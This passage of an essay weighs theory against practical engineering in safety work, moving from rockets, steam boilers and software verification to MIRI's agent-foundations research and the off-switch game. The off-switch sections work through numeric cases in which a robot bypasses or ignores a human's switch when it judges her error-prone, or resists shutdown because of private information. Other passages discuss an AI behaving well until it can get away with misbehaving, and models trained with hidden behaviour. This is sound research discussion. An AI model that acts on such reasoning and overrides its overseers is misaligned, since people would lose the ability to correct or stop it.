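Fuel was one of them. The equation shows that a rocket benefits from a high exhaust speed, and chemists can work out which reactions release a lot of energy, but a mixture may release that energy at the wrong moment. In the 1920s and 1930s European experimenters tried tetranitromethane, which tended to explode and blow off fingers. Others tried monopropellants, in which a single molecule contains both the fuel and the oxygen to burn it. The ones powerful enough to be worth using blew up at random, and rocket builders mostly gave up on them. Experimenters could use chemistry to identify promising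 fuels, but they had to test which ones would stay stable in a tank.

Materials were another problem. The post gives a temperature range of about −155 to 1,650 degrees Celsius for the parts of a spacecraft, and describes thousands of heat-resistant tiles that had to curve in two directions and fit around hatches and instruments. The history is slightly off, since those tiles belong to the space shuttle, which never went near the Moon. But the Apollo capsules needed heat shields too, and nobody could work out how to make one from an equation about momentum. Choosing a fuel also requires knowing about materials. Hydrogen gives faster exhaust, which is better according to the equation, but liquid hydrogen is so light that it needs enormous tanks, and the equation doesn't include density.

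Beth's and Alfonso's positions are more evenly matched on guidance. An error of one metre per second on leaving the Earth puts a spacecraft about 260 kilometres off after three days, even if gravity doesn't magnify it. No engine is precise enough to rule out such errors, so the Apollo crews corrected their course on the way, much as Alfonso would have suggested. They could do this because people on the ground had calculated where the spacecraft was heading and which short burn would correct its course.

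Rockets also had to be tested. In December 1957 the United States tried to launch its first satellite on a Vanguard rocket. The engineers understood orbits well, but the rocket rose about a metre, lost thrust and fell back onto the pad in flames. In 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke up because rubber seals stiffened on a cold morning. Engineers had wanted to postpone the launch, but managers overruled them, and more knowledge of mechanics would not have prevented that.

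The extended analogy also covers what people should have done at earlier dates. Someone in 1800 who wanted to reach the Moon might have guessed that better chemistry and astronomy would help, but little more. It would have been a mistake to shout at chemists for not working directly on Moon travel, and equally a mistake to stop theoretical work on orbits. In 1400 nobody could have made a useful start on either. One reader complained that the post never says which part of a rocket corresponds to which part of AI alignment. That complaint is fair, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's version. Both pieces can show that a theory may be indispensable and still leave most of the work undone, but neither can show whether AI safety today is more like Moon travel in 1400, in 1800 or at some later date.

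### Carnot's limit

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Newcomen had an engine with a cylinder and piston running by 1712. James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769. By about 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States were designing engines that ran on high-pressure steam. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, credited English engineers with creating the steam engine but wrote that its theory was still "very little understood", so that attempts to improve it were "directed almost by chance".

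Carnot wanted to know whether engines could keep improving forever, and whether another substance, such as air or alcohol vapour, would work better than steam. He began by observing that an engine needs cold as well as heat. Steam pushes the piston because heat passes from the furnace to a cold condenser, much as water turns a wheel as it flows downhill.

He then imagined an ideal engine that can run in either direction. Run forwards, it carries heat from the furnace to the condenser and produces work. Run backwards, it uses the same amount of work to carry the same heat back. If someone invented an engine that got more work from that heat, part of its output could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the furnace, leaving some work over. The pair could repeat this forever and produce work from nothing. Since that's impossible, no engine can get more work from the same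 heat than the reversible one, whatever substance it uses.

Carnot believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, which passes through an engine without being used up. He was wrong about that, and later physicists had to repair the proof, but the principle survived. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025), a critical analysis of the theory, traces how Rudolf Clausius used it to define entropy and state the second law of thermodynamics. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

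1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Take a condenser at 40 degrees Celsius, or 313 kelvin. A low-pressure boiler of Watt's kind, at 5 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere, makes steam at about 108 degrees, or 381 kelvin. The limit is 1 − 313/381, which is 18%. At 100 pounds per square inch the steam is at about 170 degrees and the limit rises to 29%. Real engines of Carnot's day managed a few per cent, so there was plenty of room for improvement, and the formula showed where to look for it.

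Carnot's theory had little effect at first. According to an Asimov Press essay, he printed 600 copies of his book at his own expense, and people largely ignored it until the engineer Émile Clapeyron drew attention to it in 1834.

Carnot settled the maximum work an engine could produce from a given amount of heat. His limit can't be used to tell whether a boiler will hold. If anything, it gave engineers a reason to take more risk, because an engine can be more efficient with hotter steam, and hotter steam in a boiler is at higher pressure. Carnot mentioned the risk of steamships in a footnote, where he called it greatly exaggerated.

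### Exploding boilers

Watt refused to build high-pressure engines because he thought they would kill people. His patent expired in 1800, and on 8 September 1803 a boiler exploded at Greenwich. The blog post *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills's explanation that the boy trained to run the engine went off to catch eels, and that a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve.

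The fullest account of what followed, as far as safety is concerned, is *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson (1992; reprinted in full in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She writes that engineers quickly learned a great deal about thermodynamics, the behaviour of steam in the cylinder and the strength of engine parts. Boilers caused most of the deaths, but engineers knew much less about how pressure builds up in them, how corrosion affects them, or why they explode.

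A different piece of theory was relevant here. In a cylindrical boiler of radius *r* with walls of thickness *t*, steam at pressure *p* stretches the metal with a stress of *pr*/*t*. Raising the pressure from 10 to 100 pounds per square inch multiplies the stress by ten, and corrosion that removes half the plate's thickness doubles it. To use the formula, an engineer has to know the plate's current thickness, which means someone has to go inside the boiler and inspect it.

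Manufacturers tried two technical fixes. Safety valves were supposed to release steam when the pressure rose too high, and lead plugs were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames this partly on ignorance of what went on inside boilers and partly on designers' mistaken assumption that owners and operators would be careful and competent. The operators had little training, and overriding the safety devices got more work out of the engine.

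Governments were slow to act. A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but nobody put this into effect. In the United States, Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat a bill on steamboat boilers. He argued that the owners were, with few exceptions, men of the highest integrity, and said he had never had an accident because he always asked before boarding whether the machinery was in good order. The US Commissioner of Patents later estimated that 233 steamboat explosions had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848.

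The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then spent six years studying boiler explosions, with help from the US government's first grant for technological research. It disproved several popular myths about steam, published guidelines for building boilers, and recommended that Congress regulate both the boilers and the people who ran them. At first, Congress preferred to rely on compensation for victims. The early laws set no criteria for inspections and no qualifications for engineers, and explosions continued.

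Congress passed a stronger law in 1852, after more disasters had killed hundreds. It required pressure tests and licences for engineers, and created the first federal agency to regulate private business. Steamboat accidents fell but didn't stop. In 1865 a boiler explosion on the *Sultana*, which was carrying several times its legal limit of passengers, killed well over a thousand people. The law didn't cover locomotives or factory boilers.

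Britain enforced high boiler standards in the later nineteenth century, and by 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people there, against 383 in the United States. The American population was about twice as large, so the risk per person was roughly fourteen times as high. The comparison is imperfect because the countries may have had different numbers of boilers per person. But engineers in both countries had access to the same thermodynamics, so a difference in theory can't explain the gap. Also in 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts responded with boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first uniform boiler code. Insurers also helped by covering only equipment that met their standards.

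Leveson says that engineers didn't understand the dynamics of steam generation until well after the middle of the nineteenth century, yet the 1852 law was already reducing accidents. Inspectors could find a corroded plate without a complete theory of boiling. An earlier theory of boilers would probably have saved lives through better valves and rules, but it wouldn't have been sufficient, because it wouldn't have stopped a captain from overloading his boat.

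### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote this for software engineers. She thought software in 1992 resembled the early boiler, because computer hardware had advanced quickly, as the steam engine once did, while the methods for making software safe lagged behind.

One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Such machines normally had hardware interlocks that physically prevented overdoses, but the designers removed these and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The manufacturer then put hardware protection back.

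N-version programming is a closer parallel to the safety valve. Separate teams write the same program, and the computer takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand uses, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. If even a tenth of each version's failures came from cases that defeat all three, the system would fail about once in ten thousand uses, more than thirty times as often. Leveson complains that manufacturers relied on the method in aircraft before anyone had properly tested the independence assumption, and several experiments had already cast doubt on it.

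She wants more theory, though people who think theory is overrated could easily cite her. Programmers once wrote a new parser (the part of a compiler that works out the structure of a program) for every language, which took a good deal of cleverness. Once theorists had developed formal theories of grammar, a tool could generate the parser automatically. She wants the same for the rest of software engineering, and thinks that safe high-pressure engines needed deeper science than low-pressure ones did.

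She also thinks that some of the missing knowledge can't come from mathematics. Finding out whether formal methods lead programmers to make fewer mistakes, for example, requires experiments on programmers. When a major airline introduced a computer system to advise its maintenance staff, the quality of maintenance fell because the staff stopped making their own decisions. A proof that the system's advice was correct would not have revealed this problem. Quality rose again after the airline changed the software to give only information, and only on request.

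### Engineering before theory

Steam engines are an obvious objection to putting theory first. *The Engineering Argument Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that they powered the Industrial Revolution before thermodynamics explained them, and that builders and metalworkers also did well without the relevant physics. The essay argues against the idea that working machines prove physicists right, but the same history suggests that engineers can manage without waiting for physicists.

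A commenter raised this objection to theoretical work on AI in response to *a brief case for theorems*, a post that asks why anyone should want theorems about AI safety. The commenter noted that central banks existed for centuries before macroeconomics, that gamblers did without probability theory for millennia, and that codebreakers read Enigma messages a few years before anyone had a formal theory of information. But the commenter wasn't entirely convinced by these examples, because Gödel, Church and Turing worked out what a computer can do before anybody had built a modern one.

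The commenter's more recent evidence came from cryptocurrencies. Ethereum's developers moved fast, and their users lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and security failures. A group that split off from Ethereum built Cardano with much more attention to formal proof, but it hasn't overtaken Ethereum. This may only show the advantage of arriving first, as the commenter admitted, but it at least suggests that formal proofs don't reliably attract customers.

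The post calls for both theory and experiments, with experiments improving theories rather than replacing them. It argues that a powerful AI needs guarantees that still hold when the system grows, when it meets unfamiliar conditions, and when something is actively working against them. Experience alone is a poor source of such guarantees. For example, people could learn little about how a boiler would behave at 100 pounds per square inch from decades of safe operation at 10, whereas the formula *pr*/*t* applies at both pressures. The history of steam shows that people can build useful machines without theory, but it offers little support for trying to make them safe that way.

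### When there is only one attempt

Yudkowsky gives a stronger reply in *AGI Ruin*. People improved boilers because the explosions left survivors who could investigate. He thinks that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. If he is right, nobody will get the equivalent of the Franklin Institute's six years of investigation. We would have to learn beforehand what we would otherwise have learned from the disaster, and theory seems the natural way to do that.

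There is a precedent for relying on theory before practice. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere by fusing its nitrogen. They couldn't safely test this, so they did the calculations. They correctly concluded that the reaction would die out, because the burning region would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

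Nine years later their successors tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be nearly inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Both teams had essentially the same nuclear theory and some of the best people in the world to apply it, but the second team relied on a wrong assumption about lithium that a measurement could have corrected.

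A theorem about AI training could fail in the same way. In the tiny network with two adjustable numbers, training conserved *a*² − *b*² only because the adjustments were infinitely small. On a real computer each adjustment has some finite size *η*, so every step multiplies *a*² − *b*² by 1 − *η*²*g*², where *g* is the steepness of the error. If *η* is 0.1 and *g* stays at 1, *a*² − *b*² shrinks by 1% per step and has lost 63% of its value after a hundred steps. A team would notice this the first time it trained the network, but that would be too late if it had relied on its flawless proof and had only one run.

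Having only one attempt makes theory more valuable, but it also makes everything else the attempt depends on more valuable. If the United States had been allowed only one launch to the Moon, engineers could not have found the trajectory by trial and error, so Newton's theory would have mattered even more. They would also have wanted more ground tests of every engine and a launch director whom politicians could not rush. Suppose a mission depends on five independent things, one of them the theory, and each has a 90% chance of going right. The mission then succeeds 59% of the time. Perfect theory raises that only to 66%, because the other four can still go wrong.

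Another response is to look for ways to get more attempts. Developers can test weaker systems first, and governments can require this. Yudkowsky doubts that this helps enough, because tests of weak systems may not predict how strong ones behave. An AI may behave well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. That seems to me the most serious part of his argument.

Nineteenth-century shipbuilders had a similar problem. They couldn't afford to build a warship to find out how much power it needed, and tests on small models gave misleading answers. William Froude worked out that a model one twenty-fifth the length of the ship makes the same pattern of waves at one-fifth of the speed. With that rule, a builder could test dozens of designs in a tank before building a ship. AI developers have no comparable rule for deciding which signs of trouble in a weak system will carry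 over to a much stronger one, and theorists would do a great deal for safety by finding one. But Froude's rule didn't cover the friction of water against the hull, so he also had to measure it by towing planks through the tank.

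## Agent foundations and the off-switch problem

Researchers in agent foundations are looking for something like Froude's rule, a principle that would hold for both weak and strong AI systems. They study idealised agents mathematically and mostly don't run experiments on real systems. Their work is the closest in AI safety to pure foundational theory, and for about a decade it was done mainly at MIRI.

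### MIRI's research programme

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He later concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

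Textbook decision theory describes an agent that is separate from the world, knows exactly what it wants and has unlimited time to think. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, might be able to rewrite its own program, and would often have to act before it finished calculating. MIRI's researchers wanted to know how such a machine should reason and what would make it safe.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, one of their best-known results. It concerns how confident to be about a mathematical fact that nobody has worked out yet, such as a distant digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. They imagined a market where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and proved that an algorithm can set the prices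 so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Such an algorithm learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10% and eventually becomes certain of anything provable, but it is far too slow for practical use.

An AI that picks the highest-scoring plan may find one that scores well for a terrible reason. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from the same year, instead starts from the plans that people would ordinarily choose, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of them, and picks one at random. No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among people, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times theirs. If people choose a catastrophic plan once in a million times and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer chooses one at most once in ten thousand times. The proof is one line, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the one-in-a-million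 figure, which has to come from studying people.

MIRI also worked on how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Omohundro had pointed out in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigibility* for an AI's willingness to accept correction, and they tried to achieve it by compensating the AI for being switched off. Suppose a robot expects 10 units of value from fetching coffee and none from being off. If its designers add 10 units whenever someone presses the switch, it has no reason to prevent that. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it won't put any effort into fixing a loose wire. If the designers add 11 units by mistake, the robot will try to get itself switched off.

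### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes another approach, modeling a robot that is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can therefore learn about those preferences from the human's decision to press the off switch.

The game has one human and one robot, and the robot moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If the robot is off, both get a payoff of 0.

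Suppose an office robot wants to delete a folder that looks unused. If the folder is junk, deleting it is worth +10 to the human, but if someone still needs it, the deletion is worth −20. The robot thinks the folder is junk with probability 0.6. The human knows whether it is, but the robot can't simply read this off. The robot's options are worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
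- asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking the human is best because the human allows the deletion when it helps and blocks it when it doesn't, so the robot avoids all the losses without giving up any gains.

Asking is still better when the robot is much more confident. If it is 95% sure that the folder is junk, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

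The result depends on a connection between the human's choice and the value of the action. Suppose a faulty circuit, instead of a human, blocks half of all deletions at random. Waiting is then worth half as much as acting. The robot that is 95% sure gets 4.25 by waiting and 8.5 by acting, so it has good reason to bypass the circuit.

### When the human makes mistakes

Real people fall somewhere between the perfect judge and the faulty circuit. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out a general formula for a human who errs. Let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the folder is junk or not. For the robot that is 60% sure, asking is now worth

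0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*

This is above zero as long as *e* is below 0.43. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does best to switch itself off. For more confident robots the alternative to asking is acting, and the human has to be much more reliable:

| Robot's confidence that the folder is junk | Value of acting | Value of asking | Robot asks if *e* is below |
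|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

A robot that is 95% confident stops asking the human once the human is wrong about one time in ten, and a robot that is completely certain asks only if the human is never wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a failure. They point out that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. But under their formula, the car would reason in the same way about a competent adult whom it wrongly believed to be unreliable.

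Blocking useful deletions also affects the robot's decision to ask much more than allowing harmful ones. Suppose the human blocks a fraction *b* of the useful deletions and allows a fraction *c* of the harmful ones. The robot that is 95% sure gets 9.5 × (1 − *b*) − *c* by asking, so it asks only if 9.5*b* + *c* is less than 1. It will keep consulting someone who approves almost everything, because that person rarely blocks useful deletions, but it will ignore a nervous person who blocks 11% of them, even if that person catches every harmful one.

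Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*U*/β</sup>), where β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 5, she is fairly reliable, blocking about 12% of the useful deletions and allowing only 2% of the harmful ones. But the robot that is 95% sure still deletes the folder without asking her, because the expected loss from her errors is 9.5 × 0.12 + 0.02, or about 1.16, while the expected loss from deleting without asking is 1.

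They also proved a formula for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of asking is

Δ = *σ*² E[π′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, E[π′] is the average slope over the robot's beliefs, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow the facts. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the same number of interruptions came at random. Wängberg and colleagues object that in many cases neither the bell curve nor this pattern of errors is a natural assumption. Their own formula doesn't require either one.

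A designer might respond by making the robot more doubtful than it should be, so that it always asks, but this lowers the average payoff. Suppose a folder is junk with probability 0.95, the designer sets the robot's estimate at 0.6, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot asks and gets 7.4 on average, though acting would have brought 8.5. Overconfidence can lower the payoff more. If the robot's estimate is 0.95, the true probability is 0.6 and the human errs 10% of the time, the robot acts and loses 2 on average, when asking would have gained 4.6. Designers therefore need the robot's uncertainty to match the true probabilities, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt reduces the payoff more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

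The robot also has to depend on the human for information. If it could find out by itself who uses the folder, it might do best to disable the switch, look, and then decide. Yudkowsky has raised a related objection, that once an AI has learned everything it can about people's wishes, it has no uncertainty left to make it defer.

### Later versions of the game

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops that assumption. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result as showing that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For instance, the robot may have seen the owner replace the folder, while the human knows only that deletions of this kind usually go wrong. If the robot can't pass on what it saw, it expects the human to block a useful deletion for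 sensible reasons.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removed the need for the robot to be uncertain about what people want. His agent has several goals in strict order of priority, so no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. Keeping the switch working ranks above doing the task. He proved that a small set of such goals is enough for corrigibility in a version of Garber's game. He defines a working switch literally, as one where the agent is off after it waits for the human and receives the command "off".

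This is an improvement, because the robot doesn't have to trust the human's judgment to obey. But the outcome depends more directly on her. The robot stops when she presses the switch, even if the timing is wrong, and keeps running if she never does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites earlier work by Milli and colleagues on this trade-off. When people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they really want can serve them better than one that does as it is told, as long as its model of them is good.

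Both approaches depend on the human's error rate, which determines whether the uncertain robot obeys and how much good Nayebi's agent does by obeying. Better theory can show which error rate matters, as it did in the work of Wängberg and colleagues, but measuring that rate requires watching people at work.

### Building the robot and staffing the switch

The game assumes that the robot wants what the human wants, that its confidence matches how often it is right, and that it treats a shutdown as evidence. Engineers don't program these properties directly into a language model. They would have to train the model to have them and then check that the training had worked, and the theorem gives no method for either. Researchers have tested whether trained models accept shutdown, and the results have varied with the model and the wording of its instructions.

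Building a working off switch also takes engineering. In the game, switching off is a single move that always works, whereas a deployed agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. One of Nayebi's criteria is that anything a corrigible agent creates must also be corrigible. He leaves this out of his single-step proof but addresses it later in the paper.

Someone also has to operate the switch. Suppose an operator errs on 5% of requests in the morning and 15% at the end of a night shift. The robot that is 95% sure will consult her in the morning and bypass her at night, if its estimate of her is accurate. She may also start approving everything if her managers reprimand her for every needless interruption. The robot then gains nothing by asking, and the switch no longer protects anyone. *The Oversight Game* models part of this problem by asking when people should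 check an agent's decisions if they can't check them all. A theorist could add fatigue and reprimands to the model, but would need evidence from real workplaces to set the numbers.

The game also doesn't address who may give the order, because it has one human and counts only an action's value to her. A real deletion might be worth +10 to the person who asked for it and −20 to a colleague. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's developer, the company that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have a claim on what it does, and that deciding between them is partly a governance choice. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It says that building a corrigible agent that keeps ethical limits on misuse is an unsolved problem. Mathematicians can analyse any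 proposed ranking of these people, but they can't prove that, for example, the deploying company should outrank the user.

Theorists have begun to study more complicated versions of the game, such as the *Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), which the Cooperative AI Foundation cites. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested that, at the extreme, their two players could represent the human race and all AI systems. At that scale, the "human" who presses the switch would have to be something like a government. MIRI uses "off switch" in this sense for the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt AI development altogether. This off switch shares a name with the game, but building it would require laws, inspectors and some control over computing hardware.

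### What reached practice

It is hard to find training code that comes from MIRI's theorems. *How theory can help AI safety* concedes that it is very difficult to see how papers on abstract mathematics would change the code that programmers at OpenAI write.

Other researchers took up the problems MIRI described more than its proofs. The Berkeley researchers presented their off-switch game as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues had posed a year earlier. By 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* could list practical approaches to corrigibility, including training models to accept shutdown, restricting their access to oversight mechanisms, and having them defer to people when uncertain. The last approach is recognisably the idea behind the off-switch game, but without the game's guarantee.

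Some ideas reached AI companies through the researchers who developed them. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, working partly at MIRI, described how a trained system might behave well only while it expected to be corrected. Hubinger later joined Anthropic, where he and others deliberately trained models to have hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it.

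David Manheim, who defends mathematical work on safety, argues that foundational research has had a wider influence. He says that much research on the internals of neural networks is meant to deal with deception, which foundational researchers had worried about years before, and that their arguments have shaped policy discussions at AI companies. One reader granted that these ideas mattered but pointed out that the early work on deception wasn't mathematical. Manheim replied that this was too narrow a view of what people used to call mathematical AI research. Still, if most of the influence came from careful argument in plain English, this history is weak evidence for the value of theorems.

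### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI put its main effort into more engineering-heavy research in 2017, but Soares wrote in 2020 that this push had "largely failed". After two years of looking for other plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023.

MIRI gave two main reasons. First, it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence within nine years. Second, politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had predicted. It still described its policy work as "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan that it knew of was less likely to work. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI employee, dissented in a footnote because she thought research was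 MIRI's strength in the longer run, and that regulators needed technical work on safety standards more than philosophical arguments.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work, but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month and hadn't yet found funding. A reader commenting on MIRI's announcement asked why an organisation that wants a pause in AI development would drop the research that people might do during the pause. An apparent MIRI employee replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he thought it did more good than harm.

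MIRI's change of plan doesn't mean it thinks laws can replace theory. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that regulators can't tell real solutions from false ones without a mature science of how AI systems think. One company will report that its AI rarely says bad words, and another that its AI hasn't managed to deceive anyone in tests. Without a theory for judging such claims, officials will find it hard to keep saying no. This applies the guidance claim to institutions, and it is a strong argument for theory. But Soares expects that people would learn from research into how AI systems think how to make them more powerful before learning how to align them, so he would rather stop development entirely and look for another route.

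The field is still small in 2026. Iliad's *Announcing* advertised a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March, the third in its series, for about 35 people. Its topics included decision theory, causality and logical induction. Matt Dellago has announced a new safety organisation, AIXI Labs. It is named after AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and gives more weight to the simpler ones. AIXI can't run on any computer, but the organisation plans to prototype safety measures based on the theory.

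### Theory without feedback

Manheim thinks Yudkowsky gave up on this work too early. He points out that nobody knows how much time is left, and that the case for very short deadlines assumes policy will fail. If policy and existing methods do keep the first generally capable systems under control, researchers might have another decade or two, but he doubts the same methods would work on systems far more intelligent than people. He adds that mathematicians often aren't suited to machine learning work, so funding them takes little away from that work.

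A mathematician who works on other parts of AI safety compared alignment to quantum mechanics. When physicists began to study very small things, their intuitions failed and they had to rely on abstract mathematics. Similarly, alignment problems might arrive in waves, and after the first few, agent foundations could be one of the only guides left.

The comparison with quantum theory is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that theorists can prepare for them. Physicists accepted the theory's strange mathematics because it matched measurements they already had when they started, such as the colours of light that hot hydrogen gives off. Another researcher disagreed with the comparison, saying that agent foundations is about agents that already exist, including animals, markets and language models, and that researchers study ideal agents mainly because the mathematics of real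 ones is too hard.

In 2021 John Wentworth made a more practical case for theory, arguing that engineers can't improve an AI's alignment by trial and error until they know what to measure. He compared this to building skyscrapers, where studying metals gets people further than piling up ever taller stone towers. He aimed to develop a "thermometer" for abstractions, a tool that could show whether a trained network has a concept of a tree or of human values. He criticised MIRI for studying reasoners that trust only what they can prove, which he saw as a poor model of how organisms such as bacteria make decisions.

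Garrabrant replied that MIRI had pursued a similar enough goal that its slow progress should discourage Wentworth, but only a little, because an average of about four MIRI researchers had worked on it. Wentworth expected the field to have a workable set of questions and methods in about five years, and that time has nearly passed. According to one critic, Wentworth later tried to turn his theory into something practical and failed.

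The critic was responding to Alex Altair, whose *Agent foundations* defends working without experiments. Altair says he spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. He says that in ordinary science people observe something and look for the laws behind it, whereas with AI we already know the laws, because people wrote the learning algorithms, and we want to know what they will lead to. He thinks the answers are contained in what we already know, as they were when Turing developed his theory of computation.

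The critic thinks this argument relies on a rare success. Computation turned out to have a simple and elegant theory, but most things don't, and most elegant mathematics never describes anything real. People tell stories about the exceptions, so theorists may overestimate their chances. Humans and current AI systems are also both somewhat intelligent and somewhat goal-directed, and the AI systems are easy to test. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either of them, the critic sees little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI.

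Altair replied that the critic had taken him too literally. He constantly checks whether his assumptions match reality, and when he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years.

That is a reasonable answer for one researcher, but it gives outsiders no way to judge whether he is getting closer. The off-switch game suggests that he and his critic are each right about part of the work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't need an experiment to prove that a robot should consult a perfect judge, but they couldn't have learned from mathematics whether any trained network resembles their robot, or how often a tired operator makes mistakes.

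Another participant had already used a theory of ideal prediction closely related to AIXI to predict that language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at continuing sequences produced by random computer programs. He checked, and apparently they do. He called the connection to the theory very loose and said he was working on a better example.

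## Formal proofs of safety: from software to AI systems

Theorems about idealised agents are hard to trace into the code that AI companies run, but theorems about ordinary software have a better record. Computer scientists have proved that several useful programs meet their specifications, and testers have then attacked those programs to see how useful the proofs were. Some AI safety researchers now want similar proofs for AI systems.

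### seL4 and CompCert

The kernel is the part of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory, so an attacker who finds a bug there can often take over the whole computer. seL4 is a small kernel that isolates programs from one another. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues described how they proved it correct. They wrote a 4,900-line specification, in formal logic, of what every call to the kernel should do. Then they proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C never do anything the specification forbids, and the program Isabelle checked each step of the proof.

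Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code and verification found another 144, so the proof was worth having. But at the rate of 11 person-years for a kernel this size, proving a program of ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years.

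Klein and colleagues said they had assumed that the hardware worked, that the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and that the compiler translated the C correctly. Compilers have bugs too, and these can put errors into a correct program.

Xavier Leroy dealt with that problem in CompCert, a compiler he described in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). He proved that if CompCert succeeds in translating a program whose meaning is defined by the rules of C, the translation does only what the original program could have done. The theorem covers only successful translations, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, three-quarters of them proof. The programs it compiled ran about 12% slower than those compiled by GCC, a popular free compiler, at a common setting.

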